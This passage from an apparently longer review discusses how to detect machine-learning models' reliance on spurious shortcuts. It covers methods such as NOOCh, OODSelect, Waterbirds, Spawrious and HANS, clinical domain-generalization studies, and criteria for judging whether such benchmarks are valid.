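Their other criterion uses the gist of the scene, meaning its overall subject. Each COCO picture has five captions. Madras and Zemel turned the captions into vectors with a language model, averaged them, and compared the result with the average for all training pictures that contain a given object. A picture containing a cow is a hard positive if its captions are unlike those of most cow pictures. The two criteria can disagree, as they do for a photograph of a giraffe with some white cows in a field behind it. Its captions are unusual for a cow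 picture, but its objects are ordinary because the cows are on grass.

They called the test sets NOOCh, short for naturally occurring out-of-context challenge sets. The table gives average AUC on the hard examples, with Waterbirds for comparison. The three specialized methods used groups defined by the label and one context cue. In NOOCh the cue was the strongest one for each object, and in Waterbirds it was the background.

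| Hard examples | ERM | Reweighting the groups | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOOCh, by objects | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| NOOCh, by gist | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.849 |
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.929 |

Group DRO improved on ERM by 0.238 on Waterbirds but by only 0.046 and 0.023 on the natural photographs. The groups in Waterbirds capture exactly how the background misleads, whereas no single cue captures the gist of a scene. Madras and Zemel therefore warn that results on Waterbirds may overstate what such methods can do. On NOOCh, giving more weight to the rarer groups worked about as well as Group DRO, so knowing the cue seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

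The use of context is easier to see in individual pictures. For a picture of a toy car on a living room shelf, the ERM model's loss was 7.24, so it put the probability of a car at 0.07%, while Group DRO put it at 87%. For a street scene with no cars, ERM gave the correct answer a probability of 1.7% and Group DRO gave it 70%. But methods that did better on the hard examples tended to do worse on the easy ones, so some of this gain would not show up in an overall average.

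NOOCh probably overstates how badly models generally do out of context, because Madras and Zemel kept the 12 tasks with the largest gap between the hard examples and all examples. Still, the hard examples had a higher average loss in nearly all of the 171 tasks. Like the toy car, objects out of their usual place may also be small or partly hidden, which would make them harder even for a model that ignores context.

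The NOOCh pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they test unusual cases within one environment. An evaluator could apply the same criteria to an out-of-distribution set that has outlines or captions. Neither criterion would find a shortcut that the annotations don't record, such as marks left by a scanner.

### Searching without annotations

Salaudeen and colleagues use OODSelect to find parts of an out-of-distribution test set where models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The method requires only the correct labels and a large number of trained models.

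A small invented case shows the idea. Four models classify six OOD pictures of cows:

| ID accuracy | Right on four cows on grass | Right on two cows on sand | Right on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 85% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Total accuracy rises with ID accuracy, but accuracy on pictures of sand falls. OODSelect uses a matrix with one row per model and one column per picture, with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong. It searches the matrix for a set of pictures on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, without using labels for which pictures show sand.

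Trying every subset is impossible with thousands of pictures, so Salaudeen and colleagues give each picture j a weight s_j between 0 and 1. A model's accuracy on the selection is the weighted average of its row. They then adjust the weights step by step to minimize

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²,

with both accuracies on the probit scale. S is the number of pictures they want, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalizes a selection of the wrong size. Without that term, the search could settle on a handful of pictures.

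With enough columns, the search could fit chance patterns in the answers of particular models, so Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models at random. They used 60% to choose the pictures, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the last 20% to measure the correlation they report. They repeated the search for many values of S and recommend using the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

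### How much of each test set has a falling line

The results vary widely between datasets. For the chest X-rays, the task was to detect whether an image shows any abnormal finding, with training data from four collections and test data from a fifth. The main text reports a correlation of 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images, but the more detailed results in the appendix give −0.46 for a subset of that size. The table uses the appendix figures throughout so that the datasets are comparable.

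| OOD test data | Examples | Correlation, all | Largest subset at −0.3 or lower | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
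| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't determine it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same with either measure. That is true of the chest X-rays, where a subset of 50,000 has a correlation of −0.83 and a rank correlation of −0.87. But on the selected parts of PACS and of hospital 5, the rank correlation was positive. For hospital 5, the largest subset with both measures at −0.3 or lower has 15,000 image patches cut from tissue slides, about 10% of the data. For PACS, the largest such subset has 20 sketches, which is too few to matter. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that the PACS selection may be too small or noisy to be informative.

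They ran several comparisons to check that the falling lines were not trivial. Random subsets of 55,000 chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, about the same as the full set, so taking fewer images doesn't make the line fall.

OODSelect does much more than collect the hardest examples, though its selections partly overlap with them. An image that every model gets wrong can't favour one model over another, and the correlation for the 1,000 most misclassified chest X-rays was zero. In larger sets, selecting by difficulty alone sometimes produced a negative correlation. It was −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the same number chosen by OODSelect.

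Similar networks may also share quirks, which would make the held-out models less independent than they seem. When Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with some families of networks and tested them on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers, the strength of the correlation changed but the conclusions did not. They also selected the OOD images least like the training images, as measured by the vision-language model CLIP. For ten PACS sketches, the correlation was 0.52 with this method and −0.48 with OODSelect. An image can therefore look very different from the training data without making the better models fail.

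A negative correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. Suppose a subset has 10,000 images, and every model classifies 9,000 of them correctly. On the other 1,000, accuracy falls steadily from 60% to 40% as ID accuracy rises. Accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 96% to 94%, but the correlation is still close to −1. The 9,000 easy images make the subset ten times larger without adding any failures, so the chest X-ray result doesn't mean that the better models fail on 77% of patients.

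In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts it more dramatically, saying that the model that is best on average "could be the worst model" for 6–75% of the new data. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 leaves 91% of the variation between models unexplained, so the model with the highest ID accuracy may well not be the worst on that subset. A hospital choosing between two models should compare their actual accuracies on the subset.

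### From a subset to a shortcut

Salaudeen and colleagues read a large subset with a falling line as evidence of hidden structure or spurious shortcuts in the data. But they chose the examples because they reverse the line. Their final test, which uses new models on the same examples, shows that the reversal is not an accident of the models used in the search, but not that the examples have anything in common.

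Suppose each picture has its own trend, so that better models do better on some pictures and worse on others, for thousands of unrelated reasons. Let these trends be normally distributed, with a mean half a standard deviation above zero. Better models then do worse on 31% of the pictures. If an evaluator ranks the pictures by trend and takes the lowest 60%, the average trend in that subset is −0.14 standard deviations. Among new models trained on the same data, the better ones would also do worse on this subset, although no single shortcut connects the pictures.

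Wrong labels can also reverse the slope of the line. In a yes-or-no task, a model that is right about 95% of patients agrees with a wrong label only 5% of the time, while one that is right about 70% agrees 30% of the time, so the weaker model scores higher on mislabelled examples. Comparing the OODSelect subset with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because OODSelect can favour mislabelled examples on which weak models are sometimes marked right.

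Researchers who check exam questions use the same pattern to find mistakes. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assume that one ability determines how likely a model is to answer each question correctly. They prove that every question must then correlate positively with the total score. Questions that don't are suspect, and when experts reviewed the most suspicious ones in nine benchmarks, they found evident flaws in up to 84%. Such flaws can badly distort a ranking. The language model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but second from the top after other researchers revised the invalid questions.

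A question can also break the pattern without being faulty, if it tests a different ability from the rest. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists spurious cues among the reasons a question might break the pattern, along with quirks of format and a need for irrelevant knowledge. The falling lines that OODSelect found are evidence against the model by Recht and colleagues, in which a single skill determines accuracy everywhere, but a shortcut is only one of several explanations that could replace it.

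Salaudeen and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their subsets are not arbitrary. They selected the subset for each size separately, yet the smaller subsets overlapped with the larger ones more than random selections would. This shows that the search keeps finding the same examples. But it would also do so in the case of the unrelated trends, because it would choose the pictures with the lowest trends at every size.

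The clinical evidence is more informative. The selected chest X-rays differed from the full test set in the patients' sex and race, and in the rates of support devices and of the label "Pleural Other", which covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs. That label applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The share with no abnormal finding was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so a change in how common disease is doesn't explain the falling line. Support devices are a plausible shortcut, given the chest-drain study's findings. But in samples this large, even a difference of one percentage point can be statistically significant, and a difference in how common a condition is doesn't show that the models used it.

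For ordinary photographs, which have no patient records, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. The description for Terra Incognita mentions frost, motion blur and glare, which are believable problems for a camera trap. The description for PACS mentions extreme weather, although all the test images are sketches. The one for VLCS mentions X-rays, although the classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers call the results inconsistent and note that such descriptions don't capture how a feature relates to the label.

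An evaluator can hold out examples as well as models. With the chest X-rays, the evaluator could run OODSelect on half the patients, look for a rule that describes the selected images, such as "has a support device and no abnormal finding", and then apply that rule to the other half without looking at which answers the models got right. If the line also slopes downward there, the rule describes a kind of patient and not just a list of images. Radiologists should reread a sample of the selected X-rays to estimate how many labels are wrong. To establish that the device is the cause, the evaluator would still have to edit it out of some images, or add it to others, and see whether the models' answers change.

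Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the rising line "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, but softened this to "can be an artifact" in the conference version. The later wording fits the results better, since the case is strong for the chest X-rays and very weak for PACS.

The subsets also depend on the training data, because each one contains examples that models trained on a particular set of environments tend to get wrong in a particular way. If a developer trains on X-rays from other hospitals, different associations may help in training and fail in the test, so the published subset may miss the new model's failures. Vision-language models not trained on the task generally did not show the falling lines. Repeating the search requires hundreds or thousands of new models, which few hospitals could afford, but a research group needs to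 do this only once per benchmark and can then share the list.

Even for models trained on the same data, the published list works better as a way to find problems than as a target. If some of its labels are wrong, a developer who trains or tunes a model to score well on it will partly teach the model to repeat those errors.

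## Building test environments in which the shortcut fails

OODSelect searches existing data for examples on which better models do worse. A researcher who already suspects a particular shortcut can instead build a test in which it fails, by recolouring pictures, pasting objects onto new backgrounds, generating images, re-sorting existing photographs or writing new cases. Sometimes an outside event makes the shortcut fail. These methods are meant to break the link between the shortcut and the label, but they usually change other things too, which affects what a low score means.

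### Recoloured digits

Colored MNIST is the simplest example. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled pictures of handwritten digits 0 if the digit was below five and 1 otherwise. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then tinted each picture red or green. Colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

Because some labels are flipped, a network trained with ERM can get a lower training error by relying on colour than by relying on shape. Shape predicts 75% of the labels, while colour predicts 85% of the pooled training labels. If no labels were flipped, the network could get every label right from the digit's shape alone.

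| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Few benchmarks have such a clear reference point. No model can beat 75% by reading digits, so a much higher test score would be a warning sign. For example, a model that had learned to read the colours backwards would score 90%.

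The test is also unusually favorable to IRM, whose advantage in DomainBed mostly disappeared when researchers tuned it without the test environment. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, point out that IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, so it meets this condition. But real photographs have many possible shortcuts, and a hospital may have data from only two or three sites.

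### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a similar test from photographs. In their dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut the birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. In the test set, each kind of background has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds (group sizes from *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026), so the background gives no information about the label. In Colored MNIST, the test set reverses the shortcut instead of removing it.

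Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy under three training settings, and ERM's average accuracy on test data with the same group proportions as the training data.

| Training setting | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
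| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

ERM's average accuracy hardly changes between settings, but its worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 60.0% on the same pictures. Under the standard setting, the network can fit every training picture, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The other settings prevent this, so ERM fits the common groups and does worse on the rare ones. Group DRO's lead over ERM is 17 points in the first row and 79 in the last, so readers of such a comparison need to know how the researchers trained the ERM baseline.

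Newer baselines are stronger. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 74.1% for ERM, 86.3% for Group DRO and 92.2% for DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced across groups. Training on copies of the pictures with swapped backgrounds reached 94.0%. With scores this high, the benchmark no longer separates the best methods well.

Pasting lets the researcher control the shortcut exactly while still using real birds. But the composite images have cut edges and mismatched lighting, and Waterbirds has only two classes and one intended shortcut. UrbanCars and ImageNet-W use similar techniques to test whether models rely on co-occurring objects and watermarks, respectively.

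### Generated dogs

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) avoided pasting by generating whole pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They made 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. Each prompt specified a breed, a location and a time of day, and some also specified fur colour or a pose. A second model then captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

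Spawrious has two kinds of shortcut. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of the breed's pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show a background that all four breeds share. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share another pair. The table gives the hard split of each version.

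| Breed | One-to-one: usual training background | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |

In the many-to-many split, a network can use the background to narrow the choice to two breeds, then use the dog's appearance to choose between them. In the test set, the background always indicates the wrong two breeds. A network that relied completely on the background to narrow the choice would get every picture wrong, even if it could tell a bulldog from a dachshund perfectly.

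With a ResNet-50, every method did almost perfectly in the training environments but much worse in the test:

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

CORAL's lead of more than seven points over ERM is far larger than any lead in DomainBed's averages. Lynch and colleagues also found that the errors were the ones the shortcut would cause. ERM most often mistook dachshunds on snow for Labradors, the breed that usually had snow behind it in training. That pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy, which unfamiliar pictures could also cause.

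A low score on the many-to-many split can result from the training data rather than a flaw in the method. The background identifies the pair of breeds perfectly in both training environments, so a method such as IRM cannot learn from the labels that this link is unreliable. It needs some other basis for relying on the dog, such as features learned earlier from ImageNet. The best method in Alavi's experiments still reached only 46.5% in the worst combination of breed and place, compared with 34.1% for ERM.

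The rankings also depend on the network. A method called MMD-AAE had the highest average with the smaller ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but scored 70.2% with ResNet-50, level with ERM. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, without a theory of why some combinations are harder, so the combinations labelled "hard" may not be hard for other methods.

Image generation makes rare combinations easy to produce, but it introduces the generator's own biases. Stable Diffusion learned from real photographs, so it may draw a corgi in the snow differently from a corgi in the desert. Finding the word "dog" in a caption does not confirm that the picture shows the right breed. Alavi ran into related problems when using a generative editor to change shortcuts in existing pictures. The edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed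 the background type. A tester who relied on such edits would often be using images that were labeled as changed but still contained the original shortcut.

### Re-sorting real photographs

A researcher can also leave the pictures alone and choose which ones go into each split. MetaShift, a 2022 collection by Liang and Zou, groups ordinary photographs by what else they show. In one widely used split, the training cats are on sofas and beds and the training dogs are with benches and bikes. All the test animals are with shelves. Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare several methods on this split:

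| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.7% | 64.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.6% | 66.0% |
| DFR | 77.5% | 72.8% |
| DDB (adds generated pictures to the training data) | 81.3% | 81.2% |

Nobody altered these pictures, so they have no pasted edges. But there are only 1,123 training pictures and 460 test pictures. The test set has 201 cats, so if cats are the worst group, an accuracy of 64% has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Group DRO's two-point lead over ERM could easily be due to chance. The 81 validation pictures are even less help to a developer choosing between versions of a model.

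The shelves appear nowhere in the training data, so the test changes the look of the scene as well as removing the old association. A cleaner test would use pictures of cats on benches and dogs on sofas, if the collection had enough of them. Every element would then be familiar, and only the pairing would be new.

Large collections with many labels allow this kind of test. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used recorded attributes to build training sets in which, for example, hair colour matches gender, and test sets in which every combination of attributes is equally common. They then combined this broken association with attribute values not seen in training or a shortage of some kinds of training example. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, though when one shift was much harder than the rest, it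 largely determined the result. Across more than 100,000 models, plain data augmentation did best overall, ahead of many methods designed for robustness.

The rarest combination limits the size of a re-sorted set. CelebA has 162,770 training faces but only 1,387 blond men, so a training set with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women could have at most 5,548 faces. If a combination never occurs, as when a breed of cow lives in only one kind of landscape, re-sorting can't create it.

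### Writing and staging new cases

For language, researchers can write the missing cases. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in 2019 with HANS, which tests whether natural language inference models predict that a premise entails any hypothesis that reuses its words. For example, "the lawyer near the judge slept" contains the words "the judge slept" but does not mean the judge slept. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, so a model that relies only on this overlap scores 50%.

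Models trained only on ordinary data still do poorly on HANS. When Alavi trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, standard training (empirical risk minimization) scored 59.0%, and training on sentences rewritten in 12 different ways raised this to 64.7%. An average of 59% could come from 98% on the pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and 20% on the others, so a tester should report accuracy on each group separately.

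Written test cases let a researcher target one shortcut precisely and produce thousands of examples from a few sentence patterns. But a model may fail on an odd sentence only because it has seen few like it. It may also learn the patterns if developers add similar sentences to the training data, and then a high score would be weak evidence that it handles ordinary text well.

For ObjectNet, also in 2019, Barbu and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions about the room, the camera angle and how to turn the object. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The performance of recognition models of the time dropped by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.

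Part of that drop probably comes from the loss of shortcuts, such as the kitchen behind a kettle. But an unusual angle also hides the object's familiar shape, which makes the core features harder to use. ObjectNet changes the background, the angle and the rotation together, so its average score can't show how much each change contributes. To isolate the effect of the background, a tester would have to compare photographs of similar objects taken at the same angle in different rooms.

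### Events that change an association

Sometimes an association changes without a researcher arranging it. Covid-CXR, a chest X-ray benchmark, uses a change that the COVID-19 pandemic caused. It is an example of the natural interventions that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend.

A change in how a hospital uses its equipment can expose a shortcut. Suppose a hospital normally uses portable scanners only for its sickest patients, and 60% of the portable X-rays show pneumonia. During an outbreak, staff start using portable scanners for everyone with a cough, to keep them away from other patients, and the share falls to 20%. A model that had learned to treat the portable scanner as evidence of pneumonia would then raise many more false alarms, even though the scanner produces the same kind of image as before.

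Both the images and the change are real, so critics can't dismiss the failure as a laboratory artifact. However, an outbreak also brings a new disease, different patients and new treatments. If accuracy falls, the tester has to show that the scanner caused the drop, perhaps by comparing portable and fixed X-rays of patients who are equally ill. An event can also strengthen a shortcut. If the hospital had reserved its portable scanners for infected patients, the same model would have looked better than before.

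The pandemic also created new shortcuts, because developers put datasets together in a hurry. ITN Online describes a study in which COVID-19 status could coincide perfectly with the source of the X-ray. The researchers trained several networks on data collected the same way as in published papers. The networks did well on held-out images from the same collection, but their accuracy halved on images meant to represent new hospitals. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the networks had relied on links between COVID-19 status and the X-ray's source, though different scanners or patients could account for part of the drop.

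### Shortcuts that nobody thought to include

A purpose-built benchmark tests only the shortcuts its makers thought of. Waterbirds can't show whether a model relies on watermarks, because its makers didn't add any. Alavi made a version with both shortcuts, in which the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures and a watermark matches it in 90%. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 91.9% when only the background was misleading, 97.3% when only the watermark was, and 66.5% when both were. A tester who knew only about backgrounds would have reported 91.9% and missed the drop to 66.5%.

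As in UrbanCars, fixing some shortcuts can increase reliance on others, including ones that nobody has tested for. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added clues, such as a tint or a border. Training the network to ignore four of the clues lowered its accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Before the fix, the first four had helped to counteract the misleading ones. The fix would have looked completely successful on a benchmark that included only the first four.

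### How strong the shortcut has to be

Builders also tend to make shortcuts very strong. In Colored MNIST, the relationship between colour and label reverses almost completely at test time, and in the many-to-many version of Spawrious, the background identifies the pair of breeds every time. A method that helps in such cases might still be useless against the weaker associations in hospital records.

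Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested this directly in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). They used records of 30,680 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital, training models on three regions of the United States and testing them on the South. They then added a column that copied the outcome but was wrong for a chosen share of patients. In the South, it was wrong for 90% of them. The table compares ERM with whichever of seven specialized methods did best in each row, which makes the specialized methods look slightly better than they are.

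| How often the column was right in training | ERM, AUC in the South | Best specialized method, AUC in the South |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% (useless) | 0.865 | 0.872 |

Without the added column, ERM scored about 0.88. The specialized methods therefore gave a clear gain only when the shortcut was extreme, and even then the best of them did worse than guessing. In a related test, the researchers added noise to patients' recorded weight so that it correlated with the outcome in training, but the correlation was reversed in the South. With the strongest version of this shortcut, ERM scored 0.209 and the best method 0.234, so even an extreme shortcut doesn't guarantee that robust methods will give a clear gain over ERM.

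How the researchers chose between versions of a model mattered more than the training method. The figures above come from choosing the version that performed best in the training regions. When the researchers instead chose the version that performed best on patients for whom the column was useless, ERM's score in the first row rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and IRM reached 0.733. A hospital with a small dataset in which a suspected shortcut fails may therefore gain more by using that dataset to choose between versions of an ordinary model than by adopting a new training method.

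On real chest X-rays with no added shortcut, the specialized methods did not consistently outperform ERM. Zhang and colleagues trained on two American collections and tested on one from Spain. For eight common findings, ERM had an average AUC of 0.862, and no specialized method beat it. For pneumonia, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's results varied by about 0.05 between runs. A model trained on the Spanish data scored 0.841, so a much larger improvement was possible.

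They also created a less artificial shortcut by removing patients until the death rate differed sharply between men and women. In the Midwest, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women died, while in the South, 10% of the men and 50% of the women did. ERM scored 0.766 and the best method scored 0.782. Adding each patient's gender to the model's input lowered ERM's score to 0.652, because it made the misleading association easier to use.

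### Three requirements for a useful benchmark

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that purpose-built benchmarks often disagree about which methods are best, which suggests that they don't measure the same ability. In worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++.

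Bell and colleagues then proposed three requirements for a benchmark that is supposed to test whether a method avoids spurious correlations:

- ERM failure: a model trained in the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
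- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they needed to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut. Counting how often the shortcut and label occur together isn't enough, because a strong association does no harm if the model can't detect the shortcut. A network that sees only grey pictures can't use the colours in Colored MNIST. Their measure K compares two versions of the same network on the worst group:

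K = log [P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ERM model)].

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If it gives the correct label of one picture a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives that label 0.2, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4. A high K means discouraging the shortcut helps a lot on the worst group. A K near zero means it makes little difference, and a negative K means the reweighted model does worse.

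The last column of the table measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows. A higher number is better.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
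| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (indoor and outdoor cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (nine-class ImageNet pictures) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI, grouped by negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants met the first two but failed the third, convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control without a usable shortcut, so its failure suggests that the check works. They don't blame MultiNLI's creators, who never meant it to be a test of spurious correlations.

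NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which offers one explanation for its conflict with Waterbirds. The two benchmarks pose different problems, and a method that removes a strong background shortcut may help little where the shortcut isn't the main difficulty. Noise may also contribute. In Bell and colleagues' runs, three methods scored 37.78%, 35.56% and 33.33% on the worst group of NICO++. These percentages correspond to 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 45. If the worst group is that small, a few images could change the methods' ranking.

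Waterbirds and Citybirds tie for the highest convergent validity score, but Citybirds is a near-copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds, and including it probably raised both scores. Passing and failing scores can also be close. On discriminative power, MetaShift passed with 2.95 and ImageNetBG failed with 2.16.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset calculate K and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They compared this with always using ReSample, the method with the best average across the valid benchmarks. Picking by K did better on five of eight datasets, but only by about two points at most, and it did nearly eight points worse on MetaShift. K seems more useful for explaining why benchmarks disagree than for choosing a method.

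CelebA meets Bell and colleagues' requirements, but they still argue that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark. Outside annotators chose its gender labels from two options, and Bell and colleagues argue that using the dataset could harm people whom neither option fits.

### Natural and deliberately shifted benchmarks compared

A natural benchmark and a deliberately shifted one answer different questions, so the same score means different things on each.

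| | Natural benchmark | Deliberately shifted benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well does the model work in these other places or years? | How well does the model work when this particular shortcut fails? |
| A high score | The model works on data like these, but may be using a shortcut that still holds there | The model doesn't depend heavily on the named shortcut under these conditions, but may use others |
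| A low score | Something important changed, such as image quality, labels or an association | The model probably relies on the shortcut, if controls rule out artifacts and harder examples |

Koh and colleagues warned that success on an artificial benchmark may not carry over to a natural one. In the clinical study, the specialized methods' clearest gains came from an artificial column and didn't carry over to real X-rays.

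Averaging scores across natural and built datasets hides how a method does on each kind. Suppose a suite has six natural datasets and one built dataset. A new method loses two points on each natural dataset, because it no longer uses a shortcut that works there, and gains 12 points on the built one. Its average change is zero, so it appears to do nothing. If the suite had three datasets of each kind, with the same gains and losses, the method would gain five points on average. The average therefore depends on how many datasets of each kind the suite includes.

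The scores aren't on a common scale either. On Colored MNIST, 75% is the best a model can get by reading the digit, but on Waterbirds it is a poor average accuracy. Random guessing gives 25% on Spawrious and 50% on HANS.

A hospital choosing a model to detect collapsed lungs should therefore set two minimum scores, one for all patients at a hospital not included in the training data and one for patients without a chest drain.

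## Testing models trained on web-scale data

A developer who trains a model on X-rays from four hospitals can test it on X-rays from a fifth. There is no obvious equivalent for a model trained on billions of web pictures, because nobody has a list of the places, styles and cameras in the training data. The training data may also have included the test set. If most polar bears in web pictures stand on snow, most of them will also stand on snow in any new test set gathered from the web.

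Researchers have studied these problems mostly with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. To classify a picture, the tester writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and picks the label whose caption matches best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the task itself. Other groups have trained CLIP models on open web collections such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned pictures, and LAION-2B, which contains about two billion.

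### When the tester can't tell what is new

CLIP did far better than ImageNet-trained networks on several older robustness tests. One of these, ImageNet-C, adds distortions such as blur and noise to ImageNet pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for pictures with similar distortions and easily found them. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on pictures with these distortions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, report that earlier research found older out-of-distribution benchmarks in CLIP's training data.

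A tester can avoid reusing pictures from the training data by choosing private pictures, or pictures taken after the model's training ended. But polar bears in those pictures will still usually be on snow or ice, so a model could identify them from the background.

The same uncertainty affects the OODSelect subsets. The negative correlation between accuracy on the ID data and accuracy on the selected examples mostly disappeared for vision-language models that had not been trained on the tasks. For these models, Salaudeen and colleagues found that the weakest correlation was 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17.

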